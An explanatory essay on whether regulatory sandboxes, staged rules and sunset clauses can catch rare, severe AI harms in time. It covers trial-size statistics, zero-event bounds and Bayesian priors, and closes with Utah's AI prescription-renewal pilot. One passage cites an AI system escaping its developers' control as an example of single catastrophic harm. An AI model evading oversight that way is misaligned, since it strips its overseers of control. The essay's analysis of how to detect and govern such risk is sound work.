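# Can regulatory experiments detect rare and severe AI harms in time?

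## What is a regulatory experiment, and what would it mean to detect a harm in time?

A regulatory experiment is a temporary or limited change in rules that a government makes partly to produce evidence for later law. Regulators have run such experiments in finance, energy and telecommunications, and in the last few years they have begun running them in artificial intelligence, where officials must write rules for products whose behaviour they cannot yet predict well. Utah, for example, lets companies test new AI products under individually tailored oversight while officials study what rules might be necessary (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*).

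Part of the appeal of regulatory experiments is that problems should show up while they are still small. That hope is reasonable for faults that appear often, but much less clearly so for a fault that appears once in a hundred thousand uses and kills somebody when it does, because a small trial may well end before the fault occurs. How far the hope holds depends on the kind of experiment, the kind of harm, and what counts as early enough.

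### Four instruments

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which selected firms test products for a limited time, often with some rules waived. The OECD acknowledges in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* that no definition is universally accepted. Sandboxes commonly take four to twenty organisations at a time, for three months to two years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. In a 2024 French sandbox, the data protection authority worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The work produced recommendations for such tools in general, including standard prompts that tell users to enter as little personal data as possible.

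A staged rule widens permission, or loosens oversight, in steps as evidence accumulates. Britain's financial regulator has taken roughly this approach to "robo-advice", software that recommends financial products to customers. A start-up first receives a restricted licence that caps the volume of its test. In most tests, qualified human advisers also checked the software's output. A firm that later meets the full requirements can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

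A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The closest AI example is Utah's "regulatory mitigation", in which a waiver expires rather than a rule. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a firm from state rules, cap its fines, or give it time to correct breaches, for up to two years. In both cases, officials must make a decision by a set date, whether or not they have the evidence by then.

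Adaptive regulation is designed from the start to be revised as evidence arrives. The European Union's AI Act is partly adaptive, because the national authorities that run its sandboxes must report every year on incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act. *Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, interprets the whole Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and considers this a source of instability.

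In practice, the instruments overlap. Utah's programme is a sandbox with expiring waivers, and it has already contributed to permanent law. It dealt with mental health in its first six months, and the legislature then passed a bill regulating mental health chatbots.

### From financial technology to AI

The idea for the sandbox came from medicine. In March 2015 Mark Walport, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, proposed in *FinTech Futures* that financial firms test new products much as drug companies test new medicines: on real customers, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and detailed oversight from the regulator. The Chancellor took up the idea in that month's Budget and gave the job to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British financial markets, according to the government case study *Science advice driving innovation*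 (2025).

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory sandbox* (November 2015) describes a "safe space" where businesses can test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The regulator (FCA) could grant restricted licences, offer individual guidance on how the rules applied, waive particular rules, or send a letter promising no enforcement action over the test. The letter bound only the regulator and did not affect the firm's liability to its customers. The FCA thought it should keep the right to close the trial.

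Applications to the Financial Conduct Authority's regulatory sandbox opened in June 2016. The regulator's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) states that 146 firms applied in the first two rounds. The regulator accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing when it published the report.

The FCA's sandbox left out part of the medical model. Investigators in a large drug trial normally calculate the minimum number of patients they need to detect an effect of a given size. The FCA instead set a maximum, allowing firms with restricted licences to test only up to the volumes in their plans. Its entry criteria covered the firm's line of business, the novelty of the product, the benefit to consumers, the need for a sandbox and the firm's readiness, but not how many customers a test would need before a fault was likely to come to light. The cap is sensible protection for the customers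 in a test, but it also limits how much evidence the test can produce.

Other countries copied the model quickly. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), over 70 jurisdictions had a sandbox by the early 2020s. A 2025 count cited by the Future of Privacy Forum found more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, of which 31 were national and focused on AI. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for all types of sandboxes, including procedures to suspend or end experiments that could cause harm (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

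### How the EU AI Act's sandboxes work

The EU AI Act's main provision on sandboxes, Article 57 (*AI regulatory sandboxes*), requires every member state to have at least one in operation by August 2027, a year later than originally planned. Firms can choose whether to take part.

A company enters a regulatory sandbox before its product goes on the market. It first agrees with the authority on a sandbox plan that sets out the test's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. If the test takes place in real-world conditions, the plan must incorporate a second document. The definitions in the EU AI Act's chapter *Measures in Support of Innovation* describe this document as covering, among other things, the population, geographical area, duration and monitoring. For rare harms, these entries matter most because they largely determine how much use the authority will observe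 and of what kind.

During the test, the authority gives guidance and supervises to identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. Any significant risk found must be adequately mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act.

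At the end, the authority writes an exit report on activities, results and lessons. The company can use the report to help show that it complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up their procedures. The exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree, but the authority must publish its annual report or an abstract of that annual report.

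A sandbox gives companies limited legal protection. A company that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for any damage the experiment does to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports critics' complaints that this liability will deter developers from joining. These rules probably both help and hinder detection. Immunity from fines removes one reason for a company to keep quiet about a failure, but liability leaves another, along with a strong reason to prevent the failure.

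A product admitted to a sandbox also may not be used by anyone there. Buscemi and colleagues divide the sandbox process into 29 activities and distinguish a core version, which consists of legal and procedural guidance, from an extended version with structured technical tests. The law does not make this distinction, but a company could complete only the core version and leave with a favourable report that contains no information about rare failures.

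### Three purposes that need different evidence

People justify sandboxes on the grounds that they help firms innovate, teach regulators, and detect harm. Official accounts tend to present these justifications together. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists better policies for regulators, compliant products for innovators, and safer products for consumers, and the OECD mentions early identification of risks alongside regulatory learning.

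Article 57 of the AI Act names five objectives for its sandboxes, including innovation and competitiveness, faster access to the market and "evidence-based regulatory learning". Detecting harm is not one of them, though other parts of the article create duties to supervise with a view to identifying risks and to report incidents. So authorities have to look for harm, but none of the stated objectives would lead anyone to ask how much harm a sandbox was able to find.

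A trial that is ample for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another. A firm that wants to know whether customers will buy its product, or whether the technology works at all, can often find out from a small group. It learns something even if nobody signs up. The Financial Conduct Authority listed among its "indicators of success" a firm that wound down its test in an orderly way for lack of customers. That was a fair result for a business experiment and a check on the safeguards, but with so few customers the test provided almost no evidence about harm.

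Regulators can learn a good deal from a single participant. The French authority needed only one tool for jobseekers to see where a language model makes it hard to comply with data protection law.

An experiment can detect a harm only if people use the system enough, in the right ways, and someone is in a position to notice the harm. How much use is enough depends on the fault. The OECD describes a chatbot in a Singaporean pilot that handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. No amount of English traffic would have revealed the leak, but a short test in Mandarin did. If a tester can trigger a fault at will, finding it depends more on thinking of the right test than on running many tests. But if nobody knows the trigger and the fault appears once in many thousands of ordinary uses, it is hard to detect without a large volume of use.

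### Rare severe harms

A harm is rare and severe if any one exposure has a low probability *p* of causing it and the loss *c* is very large when it happens. An exposure is one opportunity for the harm to occur, such as a prescription, a mile driven or a query. Over *N* exposures, the expected number of harms is *N* × *p*, and the expected loss is *N* × *p* × *c*.

A harm is "rare" here if it is unlikely in any single use, even if it happens many times a year. Suppose an AI system makes a fatal prescribing error once in 100,000 prescriptions. A trial with 2,000 prescriptions would have an average of 0.02 deaths, so it would most likely have none. At the same error rate, a national service that used the system to issue ten million prescriptions a year would have an average of 100 deaths annually.

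Fatal prescribing errors are a repeated harm to individuals. Each is a disaster for a patient and their family, but because the cases occur separately, a regulator can in principle learn from the early ones and protect later patients. It can aim to keep the number of fatal errors small and compare their rate with that of human doctors.

A single catastrophe is different because regulation has to prevent even the first one. Examples discussed in the field include an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developers' control. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog cites a warning by Paul Christiano, a US government adviser and OpenAI board member, that OpenAI is not on track to reduce the risk of a "catastrophic" loss of control to an acceptable level. The first case may be too late to learn from, because there may be no later cases to prevent. Useful evidence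 has to come from something short of the event, such as a near miss, which could have caused the harm but was stopped or happened to do no damage.

Walport's original recommendation addressed both concerns, asking for tests that would neither jeopardise consumer protection nor threaten to destabilise the financial system. A bad loan to one household is very different from a banking collapse, and that difference affects how reassuring a record without incidents should be. In KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*, the head of Utah's AI office grants that AI advances could be dangerous but says the dangers have "not manifested in a way that's a real extinction level risk". Waiting until a danger manifests is workable for prescribing errors, although patients are harmed in the meantime, but it works for a catastrophe only if recognisable warning signs come first.

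### What "in time" means

Detecting a harm in time is a race, and three durations decide it. Detection delay runs from the first occurrence of the harm to its recognition by someone able to act. Response delay runs from that recognition to an effective restriction or change of rule. The time available runs from the first occurrence to the point at which use is wide or the damage irreversible, whichever comes sooner. The regulator wins if

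detection delay + response delay < time available.

Suppose, with invented dates, that the prescribing system makes its first fatal error in month 4 of a trial. The family and the pharmacist assume that the patient's illness was to blame, and a reviewer recognises the error only in month 9. The regulator suspends the system in month 11, so detection took five months and response two. If wide use was due in month 18, the regulator had fourteen months and acted in time, though patients may have died between months 4 and 11. But if other states had adopted the system by month 8, the regulator had only four months and was too late, even though it was just as diligent.

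An experiment's design affects all three durations, though not always in the same direction. The power to suspend a test under Article 57 should shorten the response while the product is in the sandbox. The favourable treatment of exit reports brings the product to market sooner, which serves innovation but reduces the time available.

If a harm first occurs when the product is already in wide use, the regulator has no time to detect it and respond before wide use, however fast it works. A single catastrophe puts the regulator in this position by definition, unless someone recognises an earlier near miss or other precursor as a warning. For a repeated harm, the first question is whether the trial is large enough for the failure to occur in it at all.

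## How many uses must be observed before a rare failure is likely to appear?

If a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses, more than a third of trials of 10,000 uses would contain no failure, just by luck. A regulator who wants a good chance of seeing a failure therefore needs a larger trial.

The calculation is short. If each use fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Two uses in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Every other outcome includes at least one failure, so

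chance of at least one failure in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each use has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% in 1,000 uses, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000.

The formula rests on four assumptions. The uses must be independent, so that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The risk must stay constant, which it may not if the developer updates the system during the trial. The uses in the trial must resemble later use in their mix of people, requests and circumstances. Finally, reviewers must recognise every failure; if they catch only half, the trial has to be twice as large. Real trials usually violate all four assumptions to some degree, mostly in ways that make a clean record less informative, so it is safest to treat the figures below as minimums.

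### From a failure rate to a trial size

To find the number of uses that gives a chance *C* of seeing at least one failure, turn the formula around:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p* this is close to 0.7/*p* for a 50% chance, 1.6/*p* for 80% and 3/*p* for 95%.

| True failure rate | Uses for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | Uses for an 80% chance | Uses for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
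| 1 in 100 | 69 | 161 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 16,100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 161,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 1.6 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 16 million | 30 million |

A failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many uses to find.

Medical researchers routinely make this calculation. In a trial of a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, which infects the lungs, 160 people received the vaccine together with a flu jab. *Immunogenicity and safety of a respiratory syncytial virus fusion protein (RSV F)* states that this number gave an 80% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 100. The researchers chose 160 because it seemed reasonable for a first look at safety, not for statistical reasons. But readers can tell from the report that the trial would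 probably have missed a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000.

### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose the trial is over and nobody has seen a failure. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The zero-event bound is the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with that clean record. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

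(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It also appears in the "rule of three", by which the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* uses without a failure. The last column of the table shows that 30,000 uses give a 95% chance of revealing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 uses without a failure are fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than that.

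*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who described it in 1983. The paper applies it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, from a time when surgeons were reporting complication rates of zero. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The 12% bound corresponds to only about 25 patients, which is too few to show much about safety, and it does not suggest that those surgeons were more dangerous than the others.

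"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a trial of this size would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the trial.

Published upper limits can also differ because reports use different types of confidence interval. After 1,000 cases with no events, Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives an upper limit of 0.37%, while the rule of three gives 0.30%. Bland uses a two-sided interval, so if the true rate were at the upper limit, the chance of seeing no events would be 2.5% instead of 5%. Either choice is defensible, but an official comparing two trials needs to know which one each report used. The textbook approximation for a confidence interval fails when there are no events.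 It estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives an interval of zero width, as if the trial had proved that the product never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) recommends the exact calculation for this reason.

Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that, under this rule, if none of *n* patients had the event, three events among another *n* patients would still be quite possible. If general use is a hundred times the size of the trial, the same bound allows for an average of 300 events.

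Measuring a failure rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a given limit. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 fatalities. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

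### Seeing a harm is easier than proving its cause

One failure is enough to reveal a problem if the system clearly caused it, as when a log shows that software prescribed penicillin to a patient whose record listed a penicillin allergy. But many harms also happen without the system. Some patients will have heart attacks soon after using any new medical product, even a safe one, so a single heart attack doesn't show that the product caused it.

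In 2006, four people in Israel died within 24 hours of receiving a flu vaccine, and the authorities interrupted the vaccination campaign. They resumed it after investigators showed that the deaths were coincidences, since all four people were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, which recounts the episode, estimates how many such coincidences to expect in a large campaign. Using the rate of sudden cardiac death among men aged 25 and over in Beijing, it predicts one such death per million vaccinated people within a day, seven within a week and 43 within six weeks, even if the vaccine causes none of them. Monitoring people for longer can therefore reveal more slow-acting harms, but it also records more coincidental deaths.

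When investigators cannot establish the cause case by case, they have to compare people who used the system with similar people who did not. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people suffer the harm anyway, and that the system doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard approximation is

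*n* in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the power. The answer is about 235,000 people in each group.

The groups must be this large for a doubling of the risk to stand out from chance. With 235,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 47 cases among users and 23 or 24 among non-users. Chance alone moves the difference between the groups by about 8 cases in either direction, so researchers need a gap of about 17 before they can reasonably blame the system. If the system really doubles the risk, the observed gap will be at least that large about 80% of the time. In a study a tenth of the size, researchers would expect around five cases among users and two among non-users, and they usually couldn't tell a real doubling from chance.

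If a system causes one extra case of harm per 10,000 uses, it takes about 16,000 uses to have an 80% chance of seeing one such case. To have the same chance of showing statistically that the system is responsible, a study needs 470,000 people, half of them without the system.

A trial needs more people to detect an added risk when the harm is already more common without the product. If 1 in 1,000 people would suffer the harm anyway, as might happen with a product for people who are already ill, detecting one extra case per 10,000 takes about 1.65 million people in each group. Officials who know the background rate precisely from historical data can do without the comparison group, but detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 still takes more than 100,000 uses. For a trial of a few thousand uses, records that let an investigator trace each harm to its cause would probably help more than any feasible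 increase in size.

### From a clean trial to general use

Officials deciding whether to let a product into general use need a forecast as well as a bound. The forecast is the probability of at least one failure in the next *m* uses, given *n* uses without a failure.

To answer, a forecaster needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the trial. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards the rates that best fit the results. A common default is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean uses, each rate *p* has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that the next *m* uses are also clean is the weighted average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, that average is

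∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of at least one failure is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

If a trial of 1,250 uses has no failures, the chance of at least one failure in the following 100,000 uses in the wider market is 100,000/101,251, or about 99%.

That forecast depends heavily on the choice of prior. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 1. Under it, the chance that the next *m* uses are all clean is roughly the square root of *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is about 11% here, so the chance of at least one failure falls to about 89%. The chance of no failure is about nine times as high as under the first prior.

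Neither default prior describes what a sensible person would believe about a product that has reached a trial. Before any testing, the uniform prior gives only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the product fails less than once in 100,000 uses. The Jeffreys prior raises that chance to about 1 in 500. Suppose instead officials have reason to think there is a 90% chance that the product fails once in a million uses and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and fails once in a thousand. After the same 1,250 uses without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 100,000 is only about 12%.

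So the same trial with no failures supports forecasts of 99%, 89% and 12%. The trial is too small to settle the disagreement, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of prior. Officials could still ask a developer who expects no failures which prior that expectation requires and what evidence supports that prior.

Under the uniform prior, a trial must observe *n* uses without a failure, with *n* about 19 times *m*, to bring the chance of any failure in the next *m* uses down to 5%. A trial whose results were the only evidence would therefore need to be about 19 times as large as the use it was meant to justify, which defeats the purpose of a small trial.

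### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical systems in civil aircraft were commonly required to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They examined whether anyone could show that a piece of software met the requirement.

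They answered that testing alone could not. An observer with no prior belief who sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. (The forecast formula above gives the same result when *m* equals *n*.) To give a program a 50:50 chance of running for another billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

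Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a strong prior could make up for a short test. Their example is a program that must have an even chance of lasting a million hours but that engineers can test for only a thousand. Even in the mildest of their worked cases, the observer had to believe before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test contributed almost nothing.

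In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating test times. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single failure would take on average about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

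Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and the rest take increasingly long to find. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that when the average time to the next failure was 289 units, engineers had tested for 22 times that long. When the average reached 1,054 units, they had tested for 70 times that long. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so a period without failures before the repair is weaker evidence of the system's reliability afterward.

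Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would still need about 32 years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives an input a month would need only 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Many AI products are closer to the exception, since a developer can run a system on a million stored requests much faster than customers would send them. But someone then has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this checking often takes longer than running the program.

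Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument two decades later. They wrote that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the test setup was sound and recognised wrong answers. They also said that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never claimed a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000, beyond which nobody could verify software. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

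The classic result still allows useful trials of ordinary AI products. Ruling out a fatal error rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 uses without a fatal error, which is far beyond most sandboxes but modest for a popular product. Testing becomes much harder when a single failure would be intolerable, because an acceptable rate may then be one in a billion uses or lower, and the rule of three would require at least three billion uses without a failure. Engineers have sometimes avoided the problem by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that told designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, which pushed them towards separate backup mechanisms.

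### Adding other evidence cautiously

Assessors usually know more about a product than its test record, such as how its developers built it, how similar products performed or which parts engineers have checked mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed these sources in 1993 and found each useful but limited. For instance, if a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, a uniform prior gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

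Combining such evidence with a failure-free trial normally requires a complete prior, which few people can honestly state. An assessor might be 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 but have no idea how to spread the remaining 20% across higher rates. Any curve that fills the gap adds undefended assumptions, which can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

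In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, without inventing the details needed for a full prior. The reported result is the least favourable one given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Their assessor has confidence *θ*, before any testing on public roads, that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and wants to show that the fatality rate is below a less demanding bound *b*. The worst case turns out to be simple. Either the car only just meets the goal, or it is very slightly worse than the bound, which makes it as hard as possible for testing to expose. After *n* miles without a fatality, the confidence that the car meets the bound is at least

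*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles autonomous vehicles must drive without a fatality before an assessor can be 95% confident that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The result depends on how confident the assessor was before testing that the vehicles meet a goal of one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which doesn't use prior confidence, gives 275 million miles, the same figure as Kalra and Paddock's.

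The optimistic assessor needs less road testing because of the prior. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. The classical test has to be long enough that a car no better than the bound would have only a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record. But the optimistic assessor has to justify 90% confidence that an untried car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem that works without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, could justify this confidence because engineers can verify it by conventional means. That is plausible for a car, but a chatbot whose safety depends on the language model itself has no obvious equivalent.

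With these prior beliefs, the method cannot support a bound tighter than the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives without a fatality. After one fatality, the optimistic assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about four fatalities per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

The number of failure-free uses needed to support a forecast can depend heavily on the choice of prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many failure-free uses would justify an 82% chance that the next 1,000 are also failure-free. With a uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst case within those ranges. The answer rose to between 43,000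 and 52,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. This roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor may have no evidence for.

Even with a cautious prior, the basic method still assumes that uses are independent. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly. Newer versions relax some of the method's assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with tests that may be related, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) carries clean evidence into a new setting, with diminishing returns.

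Poor records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor does not know how many failures were of the dangerous kind. They found that even attempts to interpret such a log pessimistically can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A regulator therefore needs to decide before the trial starts which kinds of failure the log must record separately.

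## Could Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals reveal a rare fatal error?

Since about the start of 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The state waived some licensing rules for the trial, and the plan was for physicians to check every decision for the first 1,250 patients. If the system made a fatal error for one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error among those 1,250 patients would be 71%. The chance would fall to 12% if the rate were one in 10,000, and to about 1% if it were one in 100,000.

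Utah's trial should find common faults but would probably miss a rare one. How much it could miss depends on the trial's terms, and published accounts of those terms conflict.

### What the agreement requires

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the trial's terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The trial launched in December 2025 according to Fortune (2026), or in January 2026 according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, so the first month or two of the agreement produced no evidence.

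The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the system checks the details against Surescripts' dispensing records. Patients then answer questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and the system applies clinical guidelines to their answers. It sends straightforward renewals to the pharmacy and the rest to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

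The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamin E and the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and excludes controlled substances. Oversight loosens in three phases, so the pilot is a staged rule as well as a sandbox.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical completion |
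| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

In April 2026 a spokesperson for Utah's Department of Commerce told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians had to review the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class". Medical Economics (2026) had reported the same rule in January. The drug list has nine classes, so this rule would cover 2,250 prescriptions. The signed agreement requires review for only 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gives the same figure. The agreement is the better source for the original terms, but the director of the AI office can amend the company's plan in writing, so the spokesperson may have been describing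 a later version.

The sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, also states that phase two requires clinician review soon after each prescription. Ten per cent is the top of the range for phase three, so someone probably mixed up the phases. If the 10% figure is right for phase two, physicians would review about 350 of the first 1,250 patients' cases.

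### What would stop the trial

The agreement names benchmarks but attaches no numbers to them. It doesn't specify how often the AI must match physicians' decisions before the pilot can move to phase two. It also sets no rate of severe harm, or number of severe errors, that would pause the pilot or send it back a phase.

The state relies on discretion instead. The AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the Department of Commerce told the medical board that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. Discretion helps with rare harms because officials can act on a single alarming case, but nobody outside the office knows in advance which results would count as failure. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* would partly remedy this. Under that general procedure, the office expects companies to publish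 the benchmark results behind each change of phase and to compare AI–physician disagreement with disagreement between physicians.

None of the benchmarks in the table counts injured patients. Doctronic must separately report complaints and any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But the company may never learn of a serious bleed if the patient goes to a hospital where nobody has heard of Doctronic. Patients can also complain directly to the AI office, whose contact details the system must show them. In its plan, the company promises to review clinical outcomes annually but doesn't explain how it would collect them.

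### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all of them from phase one. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

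The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it, and a dangerous renewal that the first physician wrongly approved got no second look. The AI office's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, give a fairer comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Even so, two physicians who work from the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

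Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For rare harms, that number matters more than the percentages. If there were 250 cases, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of those, and about five would have satisfied neither physician. Even if none of the 180 contained a severe error, the true rate of severe errors among recommended renewals could be as high as 1.7%.

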